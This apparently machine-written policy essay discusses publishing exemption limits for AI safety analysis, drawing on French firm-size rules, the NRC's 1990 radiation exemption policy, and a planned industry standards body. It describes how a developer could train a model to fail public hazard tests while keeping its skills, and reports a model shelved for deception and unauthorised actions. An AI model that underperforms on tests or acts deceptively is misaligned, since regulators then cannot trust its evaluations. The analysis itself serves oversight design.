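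Developers could collect the missing data by monitoring a random sample of exempt deployments as closely as they now monitor frontier models. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent deployments without a breach would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 leaves its stated setting. Software could do most of the monitoring, so this would cost far less than the 3,000 full analyses considered earlier. The claim would hold only for breaches that the monitors can detect, so developers should also stage some breaches and count how many the monitors catch.

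## Effects of making the limits public

A regulator or a company can exempt AI systems from further safety analysis without disclosing the limits. The threshold under Executive Order 14409, for example, comes from a classified process. Whether an envelope should exist is a separate question from whether its limits should be public. Publishing the limits lets developers design models around them, outsiders check them, and citizens object to the risk they allow.

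### What outsiders and small developers gain

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that AI companies' safety policies are too vague for outsiders to verify. For instance, one of OpenAI's thresholds referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had given it. Pistillo cites British government guidance that different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. A published envelope would come close to that standard if it set a maximum score on a named test with a fixed method, but would fail it if it exempted models "unlikely to be dangerous".

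Outsiders could also find mistakes in the limit itself. A university laboratory could take an exempt model with public weights, fine-tune it for a month and see whether it becomes useful to a hacker. If it does, the limit is too loose. If the limit were secret, the laboratory wouldn't know whether the model was exempt, so its result couldn't show that the limit was wrong.

Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that publication makes companies more predictable and easier to hold to their word. Belfield proposes that companies announce, before a large training run, how much compute they expect to use, how capable the model should be and who will test it. Anyone could later compare the announcement with what happened. The figures should also be consistent with each other, since compute and data roughly predict capability. If a developer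 forecast a score of 15% on a hacking test and then reported 29%, just within a limit of 30%, people would have good reason to ask what else the developer had failed to foresee.

Belfield expects the burden to be small because companies planning a frontier run already have this information. Small developers are less likely to have it, and may never have made a forecast, but with published limits they would know what is required of them. A company with five employees could compare its model with a published limit in an afternoon, but if the limit were secret, it would have to ask the regulator and wait. In 1990, the NRC made a similar argument for publishing radiation limits, saying that deciding every exemption separately did not ensure consistent decisions.

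Some details should still stay private. Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security is sufficient and give the specifics only to governments. A public list of exempt models would show attackers which systems nobody has studied closely. But attackers can try out many models themselves, so an envelope is too wide if it is safe only while they don't know what it covers.

### French firms with 49 employees

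The best measurement of how companies respond to a published limit comes from French labour law, under which many rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report details of its employees to the labour ministry, and accept higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people together.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Many more manufacturers had 49 employees than 50. The bulge in the number of firms began at about 46 employees and did not appear among American firms.

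In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, forming a straight line on logarithmic scales. In France the line drops to a lower level at 50 employees. From the size of the drop, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees, that is about the cost of one extra worker. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures depend heavily on their economic model, but the bulge is visible in the raw data. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017) add in a later summary, *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, that the rules aren't necessarily excessive, because the study didn't measure their benefits.

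The firms just below the limit were also unusually productive for their size, because some that would otherwise have grown had stopped there. The same would probably happen with AI models. If an envelope ended at 10²⁴ training operations, the developers with the best training methods could make a useful product with 9.9 × 10²³, and their models would be more capable than most models trained with that many operations. Designers who had set the limit by studying models trained before publication would underestimate the risk just below it. They should recheck the limit about a year after publishing it, using models whose test scores or training operations are close to it.

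In Garicano and colleagues' theory, a cost that rises with every employee makes all firms above the limit smaller, while a fixed cost only produces a cluster below the limit and a gap above it. A safety analysis is closer to a fixed cost. If a full analysis costs $800,000, as assumed earlier, a company planning to spend $100 million on a model would hardly change its plans, but a company that could earn only $500,000 more from a larger model would stay below the limit. Most of the clustering should therefore be among cheaper models, and a regulator could look for it. If about 10 models scored in each five-point band up to 25%, and 40 scored between 25% and 30%, developers would almost certainly be responding to a limit of 30%.

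Clustering can be harmless. A developer that trains a weaker model to avoid an analysis has reduced the risk, which is what the limit is for. Clustering is a problem when a developer keeps the ability and changes only the measurement. French firms made both kinds of change. Besides hiring fewer people, they employed fewer part-timers, raised the share of skilled workers, invested in equipment and split themselves into separate legal entities with fewer than 50 employees each. Garicano and colleagues found that these other strategies didn't reduce the overall cost of the rules much, so most firms probably couldn't escape them cheaply, but splitting software into parts is likely to be much easier than splitting a factory.

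### Staying under an AI limit

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could split training to stay below a compute threshold. In its hypothetical example, a developer wants to improve on a model that is below the threshold. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the old model on general data instead. Each stage is below the threshold, although the total is above it.

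The EU appears to have closed this route for a developer acting alone, because it treats the developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Two companies could still use it together. If the first trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the second adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's limit of 10²⁵. But neither company has crossed a limit of its own, because the first stayed below 10²⁵ and the second added less than one-third of the original compute, the amount that would make it a provider.

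A lawmaker might leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because, according to research cited in the loopholes paper, it mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. That is plausible for small amounts of fine-tuning. But a developer that fine-tunes on general data with nearly as much compute as the original training used is in effect continuing that training.

To prevent this kind of evasion, the NRC said in its 1990 policy that it would not let anyone dilute radioactive material or divide it into small batches to qualify for an exemption. It also defined each exempt activity broadly so that officials would judge the activity's effects as a whole. An AI envelope could similarly count all the training behind a model, whoever did it, and treat several exempt models that work on one task as a single system.

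A developer who wants an exemption needs a low score on the hazard tests. If the questions are public, it could train the model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill almost intact. The model would look weak to the regulator but still help a hacker who asked slightly different questions.

A regulator can respond by keeping some of the questions private. Suppose a model scores 10% on 200 public questions and 35% on 200 private ones of the same difficulty. The 25-point gap is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator would have to run the private test itself or trust somebody else to, and it should limit how often a developer can submit a model, because every result reveals a little about the questions. Keeping questions private also means that outsiders can't fully repeat the test, which weakens the case for publication that Pistillo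 describes. As a compromise, the regulator could retire each set of private questions after a year and publish it.

Using several criteria at once makes the limits harder to evade. A model that deliberately fails a hacking test was still trained with the same amount of compute, and a limit on its network access still applies. But extra criteria also mean that a larger number of harmless models need full analysis, and they give little protection if one trick defeats several of them. For example, if the envelope consisted only of five published tests, a developer could train a model to fail all five.

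A regulator could also keep the power to require analysis of a model that meets every limit, as the European Commission can. This is the only one of these measures that covers unforeseen ways around the limits, but it removes some of the certainty that small developers wanted from a published limit. The regulator could preserve most of that certainty by giving written reasons when it uses the power and by not penalising developers who had relied on the limits in good faith until then.

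### "Below regulatory concern"

Publishing a limit also reveals how much risk somebody has decided the public should bear. The NRC did this in its "below regulatory concern" policy (Federal Register, 1990), which set out when the agency could exempt slightly radioactive material from some or all of its rules. It covered consumer products, recycled equipment, cleaned-up land and buildings, and waste that could go to ordinary disposal sites.

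| Limit for each exempt activity | Yearly dose | Implied risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in the most exposed group | 10 millirem | About 1 in 2,900 over a 70-year life |
| The same, for widely distributed products (interim limit) | 1 millirem | About 1 in 29,000 over a 70-year life |
| Everyone exposed, added together | 1,000 person-rem | About one death every two years |

A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, so 1 millirem to each of a million people is 1,000 person-rem. The NRC explained that 10 millirem was small compared with doses people accept without thinking. A return flight across the United States gives about 5 millirem, and people in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more natural radiation than people in Washington. The NRC's claim was that reducing such small doses further wasn't worth the effort, not that they were free of risk.

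Critics could attack specific numbers because the limits were public. The 1 millirem limit equals the IAEA's 10 microsieverts, but the main limit was ten times as high. The lifetime risk from exposure at the main limit was also about 350 times the one in a million that the FDA used for food packaging. The policy itself noted that other agencies treated one in a million as insignificant.

NRC commissioner James Curtiss supported the policy but thought the collective limit for a single activity should be 100 person-rem instead of 1,000. He wrote that if the agency exempted 15 activities near the 1,000 limit, it should expect five to ten additional cases of serious harm every year. The 1,000 person-rem limit was about ten times the collective dose the public received from the effluents of all operating reactors in 1986.

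According to an official NRC history, the policy met "a firestorm of protest" from the public, Congress, the news media and antinuclear groups. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. Critics feared that the nuclear industry would put dangerous waste in public dumps, although the agency had intended to examine each proposed exemption first.

Some states wanted to keep exempted waste out of ordinary landfills, and five, including Maine and Pennsylvania, banned its disposal there. The NRC intended its rules to bind the states. Curtiss found it incongruous for the agency to call a risk too small to regulate and still stop a state from regulating it. In September 1990, the agency's chairman sent Congress comments on two bills that would have let states impose their own rules on such waste (NRC 1990). A national AI envelope that overrode stricter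 state laws could face similar resistance.

According to an NRC press release (1993), the agency suspended the policy in 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but gave up that December because it couldn't get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The NRC kept its older power to exempt materials and went back to deciding individual requests under its earlier criteria.

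The episode is stronger evidence against the way the NRC published its limit than against publishing limits at all. The United States had exempted small quantities of radioactive material for decades, and exempt smoke detectors were already in people's homes. The 1990 policy drew attention partly because it covered so much at once, including waste near people's houses. It also took effect the day it was published. The NRC promised public comment on each later exemption, but Public Citizen and other groups sued because they had not been able to comment on a draft of the policy itself. The NRC might have met less anger if it had started with one narrow category and asked for comments first.

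The revocation left people with less information about how the agency judged small risks, and the exemptions continued. Anyone who publishes an AI envelope should expect someone to calculate how many deaths its limits would allow, as Curtiss did. Designers can't prevent this by leaving out the calculation. If an envelope exempts 10,000 systems and its designers have shown only that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous, a journalist can work out that up to ten could be dangerous.

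### Who decides what is safe enough

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to companies choosing risk thresholds alone. They point out that companies profit from releasing models while everyone bears the risk, and that makers of food and medicines don't have the final say on whether their products are safe. They want governments, universities and civil society to help choose the thresholds and check that companies comply. They also cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures against large-scale harm, though some added that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them. The survey is evidence of what experts want from a threshold, but not of how much risk the public would accept.

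The opposite argument is that only the companies know enough, because they have the training records, the unreleased models and most of the people who know how to test them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI, the American government's evaluator, has enough expertise and money to examine frontier models. Those insiders have an interest in the answer, but a regulator with too few testers would have to rely on what the companies told it.

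This argument is strongest for measurement and much weaker for the choice of an acceptable risk. An engineer at OpenAI may know better than any official what a model can do with a browser, but has no special knowledge of whether people should accept one catastrophe per 1,000 years. For food packaging, companies supply the measurements, and the FDA sets the limit and decides whether a product meets it. The same division of work could apply to an envelope, provided that outsiders repeat some of the companies' measurements.

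In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning a body that would take over part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was working with the others. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body would be modelled on FINRA, an organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

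According to a Chinese summary of that article, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, support outside testing before release and set the criteria for which models need an evaluation. Those criteria would in effect set the limits of an envelope, since a model that didn't meet them wouldn't need one. The planners hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

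The founders would have reasons to set the threshold too high or too low. A high threshold would spare their own smaller models, while a low one would impose costs on rivals. According to the Chinese summary, some fear that the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Most of those developers, and Meta, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations but could come under the standards later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination altogether and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

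Newman and colleagues doubt that initiatives funded almost entirely by the leading developers count as independent. They wrote more than a year before these reports, but their objection applies here too. Pistillo is more willing to let industry begin, proposing that the Frontier Model Forum could build a preliminary agreement among developers while public standards organisations define the abilities that lead up to dangerous ones. An industry body would probably produce a usable draft sooner than a government, but that draft could become permanent because nobody else has the staff to write another. A government that accepts one should therefore set a date by which an independent body must review it.

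### Loosening a published limit

Competition gives a developer a reason to loosen a limit after publishing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows this if competitors are less careful. The same version dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. Outsiders could see this change because the framework is public, but they couldn't tell from the change alone whether competition had caused it.

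Publishing the limits can also lead companies to loosen them faster, because rivals can see each change. If one company raises its limit from 30% to 35%, a competitor with a model that scores 33% can point to the new figure and do the same, even if neither company has learned anything new about the danger of such models.

Companies sometimes resist this pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI did this while Anthropic, in thezvi's view, had a clear lead with Opus 5.5. He suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. But he advised against an official commitment because of legal concerns, presumably including competition law, since an agreement between rivals to delay products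 could look like a cartel.

A published safety limit is easier to defend under competition law than an understanding between companies about release dates. Belfield argues that companies needn't worry about competition law if they disclose information to the public or to governments instead of privately to selected rivals. A limit set by law would be even easier to defend, because a company that obeys a law hasn't made an agreement with its competitors. It would also stop any one company from loosening its own limit to win business from the others.

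Legal limits can change under pressure as well. In July 2026 the NRC proposed revising its radiation protection rules because President Trump had ordered it to reconsider its limits. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) argues that the existing limits are already outdated and don't protect people enough. Whether or not the committee is right about the science, it could object while the rule was still a proposal.

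AI developers could give outsiders the same opportunity, though METR's template doesn't. A better rule would let a developer tighten a limit immediately but require it to publish any plan to loosen one, with supporting evidence, 60 days in advance. Models that finish training before the new limit takes effect would remain under the old one, so a company couldn't raise the limit to approve a model that had just failed.
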